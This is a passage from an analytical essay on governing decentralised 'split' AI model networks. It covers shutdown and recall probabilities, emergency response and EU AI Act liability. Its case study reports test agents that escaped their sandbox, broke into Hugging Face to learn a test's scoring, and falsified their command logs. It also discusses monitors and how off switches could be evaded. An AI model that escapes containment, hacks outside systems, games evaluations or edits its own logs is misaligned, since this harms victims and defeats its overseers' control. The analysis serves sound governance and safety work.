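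Some repairs would reduce the revenue that contributors share. If a network earned $1 million a month and a repair made the model refuse 5% of its paid requests, a contributor with a 2% share would lose $1,000 a month. The people it protects would mostly be outsiders, who have no share and probably no vote.

Long expects payment by ownership to push contributors to build the most useful models at the lowest cost. That could favour safety when the customers are businesses that would drop a model after a scandal, but it works against safety when customers want the behaviour that a repair would remove. Long also accepts that participants with more computing power will have more influence. If votes are proportional to shares, the participants who would lose the most from a repair will also have the most control over whether it happens.

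Ordinary companies have the same conflict of interest and don't always choose safety, but their managers can impose an unprofitable repair on the whole service. In a split network, contributors who lose the vote can keep the old shards, and if enough of them do, they can sell the unrepaired version to the customers the others have turned away. No such network has yet sold access to a model, so there is no record of how contributors choose.

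The network could pay only nodes that run the current version. That would reverse the incentive for most contributors, if the network can detect which version a node is running and a majority wants the repair.

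## What happens when the model causes harm and someone must act quickly?

Retraining is too slow for an emergency. If a model is helping someone break into a hospital's computers, somebody has to notice, confirm which model is responsible, stop it, save the evidence, repair the fault and warn the people affected. A company that runs its own servers can order its staff to do all this, although it may still be slow. Nobody has reported such an incident on a split network, so the claims here about split networks are inferences from their designs. The baseline for comparison is a well-documented incident at a company that had all the weights, machines and logs.

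### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with a test called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, with a program carrying out the commands each model wrote and returning the results. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got out through an internal server that supplied software packages, used it as a message board, and broke into Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

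OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which the on-call team decides not to stop |
| 5 July | Staff take the package server offline after an outage, and tests resume two days later |
| 11 July, 04:38 | **Attack:** agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
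| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents copy Hugging Face data for the last time on OpenAI's list |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | **Detection:** an alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on the package server |
| 19 July, 17:37 | **Containment:** staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
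| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI locks down the weights of the research model's whole family |
| 25 July | **Pause:** OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find one more checkpoint from the same family and shut it down |

OpenAI took more than eight days to detect the attack and then five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. During those hours, the agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage and took over a machine in one of its clusters. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why they ended.

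Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alerts the company missed or failed to act on. The people who led the response in July were not the ones who had seen the message board in May, and they didn't understand what it was for. Even a single owner with complete records can fail to get a warning to someone who can act on it.

Some of the response needed no central control. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the holes in its own systems, replaced its credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew whose agents had attacked it. But it could not stop the agents, which went on to attack OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. Stopping them required OpenAI's authority over the test runs and the weights.

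Connecting the two incidents took logs from both companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

### Noticing the harm and tracing it

Suppose a split network serves a much more capable model than Pluralis-8B, and a customer uses it to run agents. The program that carries out the agents' commands is on the customer's computer, and the network only receives and returns text. The network would therefore not get the kind of alert that OpenAI got on 19 July, which came from the company's own servers. The harm would be discovered only if someone read the text or a victim complained.

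Monitoring a model's written reasoning can give early warning. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors, which read this reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but they were not running on those tests. The estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI was judging its own monitors after it had studied what to look for. A split network could run similar monitors only where the text is readable, at a gateway or in the first and last stages.

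Avraham and colleagues designed Agora's monitoring to detect technical faults. Each node checks itself and quits if its graphics card fails, its gradients contain invalid values or it loses its connection. These checks would not detect that a node is helping to write an attack program.

Confirmation is harder still, because a victim's logs record the attacker's commands but not which model wrote them. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack and still could not identify the model. If a victim suspected a split network, someone would have to search the network's stored requests for the same commands at the same times. If the network stores no requests, investigators can't use it to confirm the suspicion or rule it out.

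### Containing it

The mildest measure is to cancel the credential of the customer whose agents are causing harm. The issuer can do this in minutes, provided that the nodes check credentials, but the customer may have others. The next mildest is to add a filter at the two ends of the model. Both measures depend on a few identifiable people and don't require the owners of the middle stages to act.

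If those measures fail, the network has to pause the whole service. Pluralis could have done this to Pluralis-8B by switching off the machines at the two ends. If there is no operator, the order has to reach individual owners, and the model keeps running as long as every stage has at least one working node. Take the earlier example of ten stages with ten replicas each, and assume that the nodes that stop are spread at random. If 90% of nodes stop, the chance that at least one stage has no working node is about 99%. If 80% stop, it is 68%. If half stop, it is only 1%, so a bare majority can slow the service down but is very unlikely to stop it.

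The owners' software could be set to pause when it receives a signed message. The service could then stop within seconds, even while the owners are asleep, as long as enough of them have left that feature in place. But anyone who stole the signing key could switch off the service whenever they liked, so the network would need to divide the key among several people.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule works only because somebody is on call, has permission to stop the run and can reach the machines. A network could write the same default into its software, but it would have to decide in advance whose alerts count.

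Stopping the service also leaves copies of the weights behind. OpenAI found its stray checkpoint inside its own company six days after the lockdown. In a split network, such copies would be on machines that only their operators can search, so shutting the model down permanently would be harder than pausing it.

### Saving a version that still fits together

Investigators need the model as well as the logs. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught it the behaviour. Investigators would have to run the model again to answer the first question, and would need records and checkpoints from training to answer the second. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

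When one company stores a model, its staff can save it by copying a file, but saving an unextractable model requires copies of its different stages that all come from the same interval between morphing steps. Long and colleagues do not describe how to save such a set, so the procedure below is derived from their construction, using their example of a morphing step every 30 seconds.

Suppose the network morphs at noon and every half minute after that. At 12:00:20, someone sends the order "save your shard now". Half the nodes receive it at 12:00:25 and save at once. The others receive it at 12:00:35, after the next morphing step. If the second stage is only in the first group and the third stage only in the second, the saved shards don't fit together. A usable order has to work differently:

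1. It names a future interval, such as the one that begins at 12:02:00, so that every node has time to receive it.
2. Each node copies its shard before 12:02:30.
3. Each node signs a hash of the copy together with the number of the interval, so that nobody can quietly replace the copy later.
4. Someone checks that at least one node in every stage has reported a copy.

Software can react within thirty seconds, but people need longer. A stage with a billion weights is about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, which an ordinary solid-state drive can write in a few seconds. If the nodes already keep high-precision copies on disk to limit rounding errors, each only has to keep the old file when it writes the new one.

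A network whose software lacks this function could suspend morphing instead. All shards would then keep fitting together, and the owners would have hours to copy them. The network should also stop admitting or moving nodes during that time, or an attacker could collect the stages one after another. Even then, a hacker would have more time to break into other people's machines while the shards still match.

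An emergency team may be able to preserve a model even if it can't stop it. The replicas that make the model hard to pause also make it easy to snapshot, because one saved copy of each stage is enough. In the network of ten stages with ten replicas of each, an order to save copies has a 99% chance of producing a complete set if the operators of half the nodes obey, and a 75% chance if only 30% do.

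OpenAI detected the attack more than eight days after it began, or about 24,000 morphing steps at this rate. If the network had frozen its model for public use, the delay would do little damage, because a snapshot from today should behave like last week's model, but if it had kept training, last week's model would be gone.

Regular snapshots would solve that problem but weaken the protection against theft. Shards saved from the same interval keep fitting together, so a thief could collect them over months, as if the network had never morphed. To prevent this, the network could encrypt the saved shards and divide the key among, say, nine trustees, so that any five could open a snapshot together. Investigators could then assemble it in sealed hardware. Nobody appears to have built this for a morphing model.

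As with an audit copy, a dishonest node could save a clean shard in place of an altered one, so investigators would have to compare the snapshot's answers with the recorded ones. They would also need to know which replicas handled each request, because a fault in one replica may not be in the snapshot.

### Who keeps the prompts?

Agora's nodes keep no record of the texts they process, so a serving network with the same design would hold no evidence in its middle stages. Any record of what people asked and what the model answered would have to come from the two ends or from a gateway.

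METR's investigation used such records to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody could have established from Hugging Face's logs alone. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. From the agents' reasoning, they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal answers.

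Even these central records had flaws. Some activity was missing, and the investigators had to return twice, once because OpenAI wanted to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. In a split network, the owners of the machines could also edit the logs. If each gateway regularly published a hash of its latest entries, later edits would be detectable, but the hash would not reveal entries that were false from the start.

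Logging every request takes little storage but puts users' privacy at risk. If a service handles a million requests a day and each has about 2,000 tokens of text, a day's log takes up around 8 gigabytes, so an ordinary disk can hold several months of logs. A month of logs contains 30 million conversations, some of which include medical details, passwords or business plans.

A company's customers have to trust one organisation with their prompts and answers. In a split network without a trusted gateway, anyone who runs the first stage can read the prompts, and anyone who runs the last can read the answers. Owners of middle stages see only activations, but they could send their own requests, record the resulting activations and train a program to guess the text from them. Morphing would repeatedly break such a program unless the program used the neuron values inside a stage.

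A network that keeps no logs protects its customers' privacy but makes an attack nearly impossible to trace. It could instead encrypt its logs and give the key to the same kind of trustees who guard the snapshots. The trustees could then open the records of one customer or one afternoon and leave the rest sealed. That would protect stored conversations, but it wouldn't stop the owner of a first-stage node from copying prompts as they arrive.

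Investigators may also need a model they can run privately. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left them. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An unextractable model could not have done this job, because nobody can run it privately, and sending the log through a public network would have exposed the credentials to strangers.

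### Repair, restart and warning the victims

OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilt the affected cluster and blocked the test from running. They now allow work with the models to resume case by case, under new restrictions. The owners of a split network would rely on filters and cancelled credentials until they had agreed on a repair and trained it into the model. They would also need a rule for who may approve a restart. Contributors lose income for every hour of a pause, so many will want it to be short.

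Somebody also has to warn the victims. OpenAI could warn Hugging Face because OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face's credentials, and it had already reported a flaw in the package server to the developer, JFrog, on 6 July. But Hugging Face waited five days after its own announcement for a public answer about who was responsible, and by then it had gone to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. In a split network, only people who can open the logs could find out who else had been attacked. If none of them is responsible for contacting victims and authorities, a legal deadline for reporting won't ensure that anyone does.

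### How quickly do groups without an owner act?

Blockchains offer the nearest precedents for emergency decisions by many independent operators. A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers maintain together. On most newer blockchains, computers called validators approve each entry, and their influence depends on their stake, the tokens they and their supporters have deposited.

The oldest case is the theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 June 2016, a thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's code prevented the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave the community time to argue. In an informal poll, about 87% of the votes supported taking the money back, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On 20 July, most of the network switched to a version of the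 ledger that returned the money. Opponents kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

BNB Chain acted much faster in October 2022, when an attacker created 2 million BNB tokens with counterfeit backing, worth more than $500 million. Its staff contacted the chain's 26 active validators one by one, and the validators halted the whole chain about four hours after the first false transaction. By then, roughly $100 million had left the chain.

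On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours, Sui's validators began refusing his transactions, which froze about $160 million. He had already moved the rest to Ethereum. Returning the frozen money required a separate vote, which ended a week after the theft with 90.9% of the stake in favour.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, gives emergency powers to an elected Security Council of 12 people, nine of whom must sign any emergency action. In April 2026, the council froze about 30,000 ether linked to a theft from a service called KelpDAO, within three days of the theft.

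| Case | Action | Time since the theft | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Return of the money | 33 days | Most of the network, after a poll with about 87% in favour |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Halt | About 4 hours | 26 active validators |
| Sui, 2025 | Freeze | Hours | Validators with over a third of the stake |
| Sui, 2025 | Return of the money | 7 days | 90.9% of the stake |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | Freeze | Under 3 days | At least 9 of 12 council members |

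Groups without an owner have acted within hours when a small number of known operators could be reached directly, but their broad votes took days or weeks. A split network that wants to respond quickly would therefore need something like Arbitrum's council, with power to cancel credentials, order a snapshot and call a pause that expires unless a wider vote extends it.

Token voting may be less broad than it looks. In 2022 Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, examined ten large organisations governed by token votes and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. This concentration can speed up a decision, because a few large holders can settle it among themselves. But as with repairs, the largest shareholders in a split network would lose the most money from a pause.

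A split network is harder to stop than the blockchains in these cases. Sui needs validators with more than two-thirds of the stake to approve every transaction, so validators with a little over one-third can block a thief's transfers. A split model needs no such agreement and works as long as one node in each stage keeps running. If a third of the nodes in the example network stopped, the chance that the service would be interrupted would be far below 1%.

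Everyone can also see a theft on a blockchain, because the stolen tokens move on a public ledger, whereas nobody publishes a model's conversations with its users. A council that can act in four hours helps little if people raise the alarm only after eight days, as happened at OpenAI, so a split network would probably gain more from better monitoring than from faster votes.

A vote can return money only if the money is still on the ledger. It can't take back attack instructions already saved or make stolen credentials secret again. Such harm is more like the $100 million that left BNB Chain before the halt. In the Hugging Face case, the agents copied the last data on OpenAI's list 44 hours after they obtained the first secrets. A two-day vote on whether to stop the model would have ended too late, even if everyone had known about the attack from the start. The network would have to pause automatically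 on a serious alert and use the vote to decide when to restart.

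## Can such a model be shut down or recalled?

A pause lasts only as long as the owners keep their machines off. Stopping a model permanently requires shutting it down and then recalling it, so that nobody can restart it from remaining copies. In a split network, both tasks require leaving at least one stage of the model with no nodes. Whether anyone can do this depends more on which nodes leave than on how many.

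Nobody is known to have tried to shut down or recall such a model against its owners' wishes. The probabilities here are derived from the layout Long and colleagues describe, and the precedents come from other kinds of network.

### The No-Off Problem

Long named this difficulty in December 2024 and called it the core risk of Protocol Learning. A few people at a company can stop its model by ordering the servers switched off, but a split model keeps running as long as the machines still online can hold all of its parts. Long concludes that stopping it would require all participants to withdraw within a short time. A capable model earns money, so every owner who leaves gives up income. Each departure also makes room for a newcomer who wants that income. Long adds that a model able to influence people could attract more machines without being self-aware.

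Long cites Bitcoin as evidence that payment can build a very large network. Its participants used about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, while the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Long also mentions deliberately disrupting training as an emergency measure, but that would not stop a finished model.

Kryś and colleagues call the same problem "shutdownability" and compare split networks with open-weight models. Anyone can copy open weights, but serving them to many people takes specialised chips, which most people cannot afford and which are mostly in large data centres. A government can intervene at those data centres, but a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

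Long is right about the incentives, but he overstates how many participants have to leave for the model to shut down. The model needs every stage, so it stops as soon as one stage has no working node.

### How many nodes have to leave?

Suppose a model has S stages with R replicas each, and each node leaves independently with probability q.

1. All R replicas of a particular stage leave with probability q^R.
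2. That stage therefore survives with probability 1 − q^R.
3. All S stages survive with probability (1 − q^R)^S.
4. The model stops with probability 1 − (1 − q^R)^S.

A model split into ten stages with 30 replicas each runs on 300 nodes. If each node leaves with probability 0.8, about 60 remain on average. The model then runs more slowly, but the chance that it stops is only about 1%. That chance rises to 35% if the probability of leaving is 0.9, and to 91% if it is 0.95.

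But if the 30 nodes that hold one stage, a tenth of the network, leave together, the model always stops. In the Pluralis-8B run, which had about 104 nodes at a time, losing the eight machines in the head would have been enough. Avraham and colleagues report that a mild version of this happened by accident around step 38,000, when one body stage lost much of its computing power and the whole run slowed down.

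Anyone trying to empty a stage has to know which nodes hold it. This was easy to find out in Agora, because nodes announced themselves in the shared directory under a label that included their stage. For unextractable models, Long and colleagues instead propose a network that assigns nodes to stages at random and hides the assignments from them. The secrecy is meant to make theft harder, but it also makes the model harder to shut down. An insider could probably still work out part of the layout by recording which addresses exchange activations with their node.

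Real departures are also not independent. If one cloud company hosts every replica of a stage, it can remove them all with a single decision. Participants could guard against this by spreading each stage's replicas over several companies and countries.

The number of replicas affects theft as well as shutdown. The table assumes ten stages, and its last column uses Long and colleagues' formula for an attacker who controls 0.1% of all nodes, with a morphing step every 30 seconds.

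| Replicas per stage | Model stops if 80% leave | If 90% leave | If 95% leave | Attacker gets a coherent set within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Below one in a billion |
| 30 | 1% | 35% | 91% | 0.002% |
| 100 | Practically never | 0.03% | 6% | 76% |

Extra replicas therefore make the model both harder to stop and easier to steal for an attacker with a fixed *share* of the nodes. An attacker with a fixed number of machines gains nothing if the pool of nodes grows as fast as the number of replicas.

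Cutting the model into more stages helps with both problems. With 50 stages of 30 replicas, losing 90% of nodes has an 89% chance of stopping the model instead of 35%, and a thief has to collect 50 matching shards instead of ten. The holders of any one stage then make up only 2% of the network. However, each token takes longer because it has to pass through more machines.

### Newcomers, saved shards and backups

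These figures are for a network in which nobody replaces the nodes that leave. In the Pluralis-8B run, replacements were plentiful. The network refused more than 3.3 million requests to join, 89% of them because it was full. Contributors' nodes dropped out 607 times, yet the number online stayed at about 60 for the last five weeks.

A replacement node could be ready within minutes. In an unextractable network that morphs every 30 seconds, a newcomer waits one minute for a stage. Copying a shard of a billion weights at 32-bit precision then takes a little under three minutes at 200 megabits per second. Emptying a stage would require taking all 30 of its nodes offline within about those few minutes, or blocking new admissions beforehand. Persuading the owners to leave one by one over a week would not empty the stage if 30 other people were waiting to join.

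If the last node in a stage disappears and nobody has saved its weights, however, a newcomer has nothing to copy. The other owners could freeze their stages and train a new one to fit between them. Long and colleagues describe the same method as an attack, in which a thief keeps the weights he has and trains the rest, but they don't estimate how much computing this would take. It would presumably take much less than training the whole model again, so anyone who wants a permanent recall should destroy more than one stage.

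A recall requires someone to erase or seize the disks, because each node's high-precision copy of its shard stays on disk when the machine is switched off. Morphing wouldn't make the last shard saved from an empty stage obsolete. A morphing step needs a node on each side of a boundary, so the boundaries around an empty stage can't change, however often the other stages morph. An owner who unplugs his machine could therefore help restart the model days later.

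The chance that a complete model survives is calculated the same way whether owners erase their shards or leave the network. If 90% of the owners in the 300-node network erase their shards and 10% secretly keep theirs, there is a 65% chance that the remaining shards cover all ten stages. The owners who kept their shards would still have to find one another and agree to restart the model, but having recently been in the same network might make this easier.

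Backups can make a recall simpler or much harder. A single set of Agora's checkpoints was enough to restart everything. Encrypted snapshots would be easier to withdraw. If any five of nine trustees can open a snapshot, any five can also make it unreadable by destroying their parts of the key, as long as nobody has kept a duplicate of those parts or an unencrypted copy of the snapshot.

### Is it easier to recall than an open-weight model?

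Nobody can realistically recall open weights once many people have downloaded them. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

A company can delete a model it has never released, but outsiders can't confirm the deletion. Barnett argues that even if every copy were gone, one government might be unable to prove this to another. The company itself may not know whether any copies remain, as OpenAI's stray checkpoint showed.

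An unextractable model looks easier to recall than open weights because, if the design has worked, no complete copy exists outside the network. The authorities would need to erase all the shards of only one stage, perhaps 30 disks, whereas copies of an open model could be on thousands of unknown machines. Shards saved on different dates don't fit together, so most leftover shards would be useless.

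An unextractable model offered as a public service could instead be harder to stop than an open-weight model that a few large hosts have agreed to drop. Kryś and colleagues argue that an open-weight model needs someone to run it, and that anyone who runs it for millions of users depends on data centres that a government can find. The owners of an unextractable model supply their own computers, which may be in many countries, and each owner earns money while the service continues.

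How much this matters depends on who the dangerous users are. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. Closing the large data centres to an open model would greatly reduce its number of users, but a criminal group with a few chips of its own could keep running it. The same group could not keep running an unextractable model after its network stopped, because the group would not have the full weights.

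An unextractable model is probably easier to recall than an open-weight one, but harder to shut down as a public service. It is easier to recall only until someone collects a coherent set of weights, which gives that person the equivalent of open weights.

A shutdown could cause the model's weights to leak. If a government cuts off the participants' income, they no longer have a financial reason to keep their shards apart, and a group whose shards cover every stage could pool them and publish the model out of anger or principle. Long and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A government would be safer if it secured the disks of at least one stage before announcing the shutdown.

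| Type of model | Where complete copies are | How its public service could end | Whether recall is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company model | On the company's servers and backups | The company switches it off | Yes, but outsiders can't verify it |
| Open-weight model | With anyone who downloaded it | Large hosts refuse to run it, while small users continue | Practically no |
| Split model with an operator, such as Pluralis-8B | With the operator | The operator switches off a stage that only it runs | Yes, if the operator deletes its copies and contributors lack at least one stage |
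| Unextractable model without an operator | Nowhere, if the design works | One stage loses all its nodes faster than newcomers arrive | Perhaps, by erasing every shard of at least one stage |

Neither shutdown nor recall undoes what a model has already produced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. On this account, an off switch works if people can recognise the danger in time, reach the parts responsible and stop them without causing a greater hazard. An unextractable network makes the parts hard to reach. Stopping the model could also be hazardous if hospitals or power companies came to rely on it, because a network has no support staff to move them to another provider first.

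### Levers outside the network

The best way by far to intervene is through an operator. Pluralis could stop a run like Pluralis-8B without contacting any contributors, for instance by letting all the nodes' credentials expire. A government would need to persuade or compel only one company, but Long and colleagues' design has no such company.

User credentials are a weaker point of control. If a central party issues them, it can cancel them and leave the model without customers. But Long wants credentials to be transferable so that contributors can sell access, which means a buyer could resell them to someone the issuer has banned. Even without customers, the model would remain intact on the owners' disks.

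If owners take part for the return, as Long argues, they should leave when payments are cut off. A graphics card that draws 450 watts costs about $50 a month to run at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an owner who earns less than that loses money. Banks and card companies could refuse to handle customers' payments. If customers pay in cryptocurrency, governments could pressure the exchanges where owners convert it to ordinary money, though some owners would find other ways. Even then, a few enthusiasts might stay at a loss. In the 300-node example, if each owner has a 90% chance of leaving, the model still has about a two-in-three chance of surviving. Cutting off income probably works best at discouraging newcomers, which makes the other measures more effective.

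Hosting companies may be able to disrupt a network even when it is described as running on "consumer hardware". Avraham and colleagues report that half of the contributors' nodes in the Pluralis-8B run had more than about 500 gigabytes of main memory. Home computers rarely have a tenth of that, so many of the nodes were probably on rented or professional servers, although the report doesn't give their locations. If so, a handful of cloud companies could have removed a large part of the network by enforcing their terms of service. To prevent this, organizers could require contributors to use machines at home, but the network would then have fewer and slower nodes.

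An investigator who can identify participants can target a single stage. Pluralis kept a database of each account, its machines, their stages and their recent activity. With such a list, an investigator could first approach the holders of the stage with the fewest holders. Without it, the investigator could join the network, record other nodes' internet addresses and, if the law allowed it, ask internet providers who was using them. Owners can hide their addresses behind relays, but the added delay could exceed a limit like Agora's.

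The last means of control is the supply of chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explains that chips appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and count, can be withheld from buyers, and come from a concentrated industry. The paper adds that training on consumer machines works directly against this form of control. Kryś and colleagues reply that decentralised training changes how people use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need, so export controls still matter.

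Both points are fair, but neither helps much once a model exists. Restricting new chips could limit the size of the next network, but the cards needed to run the present one are already in their owners' machines. Barnett's plan would bring all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, but a network of single cards could fall below any practical limit. He suggests that internet providers might look for suspicious transfers instead. That could work during training, when a contributor might need up to 186 megabits per second, according to Avraham and colleagues. Serving a finished model requires no gradients or averaging, so its traffic would be much harder to notice.

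### How others have stopped peer-to-peer systems

The history of file sharing shows that a network is easier to shut down when it depends on a central component. Napster kept the index of its users' music on its own servers, and a court order led it to shut down in 2001. LimeWire's users exchanged files directly. In 2010 a US court ordered the company to disable its software, but a modified version appeared within weeks, and the underlying network kept running.

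Police have also taken down botnets, networks of computers that criminals control through malicious software. In June 2014, the FBI and police in several other countries disrupted GameOver Zeus, which had infected between half a million and a million machines. The infected computers passed commands directly to one another, so there was no main server to seize. Investigators sent them false lists of neighbours so that they would connect to servers the authorities controlled. They also blocked the internet addresses that the criminals used as a backup. A new version without this peer-to-peer system appeared the next month.

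The action against GameOver Zeus was a shutdown, because the malware stayed on infected computers until their owners removed it. The August 2023 action against another botnet, Qakbot, was closer to a recall. The FBI, which had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, took control of part of the botnet's infrastructure and sent the computers a program that uninstalled the malware.

These operations suggest that even a large network can be taken down, but they are a poor guide in other ways. The owners of infected computers didn't know they were taking part and were usually glad to have the malware removed, whereas the owners of computers in a split network joined deliberately and could reinstall whatever the police deleted. In a network like Agora, false neighbours also couldn't join without a signed credential. An agency with the signing key could get in, but it would then already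 have the operator's cooperation or equipment.

Bitcoin is the closest parallel to a network whose members are paid. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, it had nearly half of the world's mining capacity. The network's computing power fell by about half in two months, but it recovered by the end of the year because miners moved abroad, others expanded and some continued in secret. This supports Long's claim that returns attract replacements, and it suggests that a ban in one country wouldn't stop a split model either. If half of the nodes in the 300-node network left at random, the chance of losing a whole stage would be about one in 100 million.

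A split model has a weakness that Bitcoin lacks, because no node can run the whole model alone, while any Bitcoin miner can do the whole job. If the banned half included every holder of one stage, the model would stop, and newcomers elsewhere could not revive it without a saved copy of that stage's weights.

### Stops built into the network

Designers could build an off switch into the network before launch. With a quorum switch, nodes stop and erase their shards when enough keyholders sign an order. If an order needs k signatures from n keyholders, an attacker has to compromise k of them to misuse the switch and n − k + 1 to block it. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, either attack requires five. Raising the threshold to seven makes a false order harder to issue, but lets three stubborn or bribed keyholders block a genuine one.

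*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions about an off switch for AI development across a whole country or the world, such as who should control it and how to protect it from human hackers or from a misaligned AI that uses it to turn off other AI systems. A split network would face smaller versions of these problems. A competitor might bribe keyholders to destroy the model, or a persuasive model might talk them out of stopping it. Erasing the model should require more signatures than pausing it, because erasure can't be reversed.

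A quorum switch also depends on owners keeping the function in their software. If 10% of the owners in the 300-node network remove it, and the stages they hold are random, there is a 65% chance that together they hold all ten stages and can keep the model running.

The most direct answer to the No-Off Problem is to make permissions expire. If each node needed a new permit every week, for example, inaction would stop the model instead of keeping it running. Agora's expiring credentials already work somewhat like this, with Pluralis as the only issuer.

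Whoever issues the permits controls whether the model can run. An issuer could demand money for each renewal, and an attacker could stop the model by keeping the issuer offline for a week. If the contributors elect the issuer, renewal is more likely to become a formality, because they lose income when a permit lapses. Owners can also remove the expiry check, just as they can remove a quorum switch. To prevent that, the network could keep each shard in sealed hardware that decrypts it only when it receives a valid permit. Owners would then have to break the hardware, but nobody appears to have built this for a split model.

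Under a stake penalty, every owner would pay a deposit and lose it if they kept running the model after a stop order. Long proposes deposits to discourage false work in training, and they could also be used to enforce a stop order. The penalty is limited because the network can take a deposit only once. An owner who loses a $1,000 deposit but earns $200 a month from an outlawed copy of the network recovers the loss in five months.

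A majority could also misuse these penalties, for example by taking the deposits of owners who refuse a harmful update. Some blockchains already penalise computers that go offline, to keep the service reliable, and the people running a split network would be tempted to do the same. An owner who switched off his machine because he thought the model was dangerous would then be penalised, while owners who ignored the danger would not. The network would have to suspend that rule as soon as anyone with the authority to order a stop did so.

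## Who answers for the model in law?

A regulator that wants to stop a model has to order someone to do it, and AI laws mostly assume that this is the company that developed the model, which usually also runs it. A split network may have hundreds of contributors, and the people a regulator can find most easily may be unable to comply. The European Union's AI Act works fairly well when somebody coordinates the network, but badly otherwise. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these laws to a split model yet, so the conclusions here about such models are inferences from the legal texts.

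### The provider under the AI Act

The Act places its duties for AI models on the "provider". Under *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, a provider is a person, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it gives the model away. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count access over the internet as supply. A network that sold credentials to customers in France would therefore place its model on the EU market even if all its nodes were in Canada.

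Under the guidelines' single paragraph on joint projects, if a consortium has different people develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. Pluralis would easily count as the provider if it sold access to Pluralis-8B, because it admitted the contributors, ran both ends of the model and gave the model its own name. If an unextractable model had no operator, the group would be the only candidate. Because the guidelines aren't binding, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether "other body" can mean several hundred strangers who know one another by account names.

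A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there before launch, but a network without managers has nobody to make that appointment. If the European Commission could work out whom to accuse, it could easily prove that no representative had been appointed.

A morphing model would remain one model in law even though the hash of its weights changed every 30 seconds. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through any later training by the provider.

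Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. For Pluralis-8B, that would mean training on about 167 billion more tokens. A rebel group could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computation, so it would not become a provider under this test.

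### A public recipe earns no exemption

Article 53(2) of the Act exempts some open-source developers from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a similar rule exempts them from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission adds that they must not charge for the model, for example by offering it only on their own paid platform.

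An unextractable model fails these conditions by design, because its weights are secret, nobody can redistribute it, and users pay for credentials. It fails them even if its code and training data are public.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, because releasing weights reveals little about either. The people behind an unextractable model trained on public data could easily write that summary, but they would also have to provide all the documentation from which open-weight developers are exempt. That seems fair, because outsiders can't test the finished model just by knowing how it was trained.

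### How large would the run have to be?

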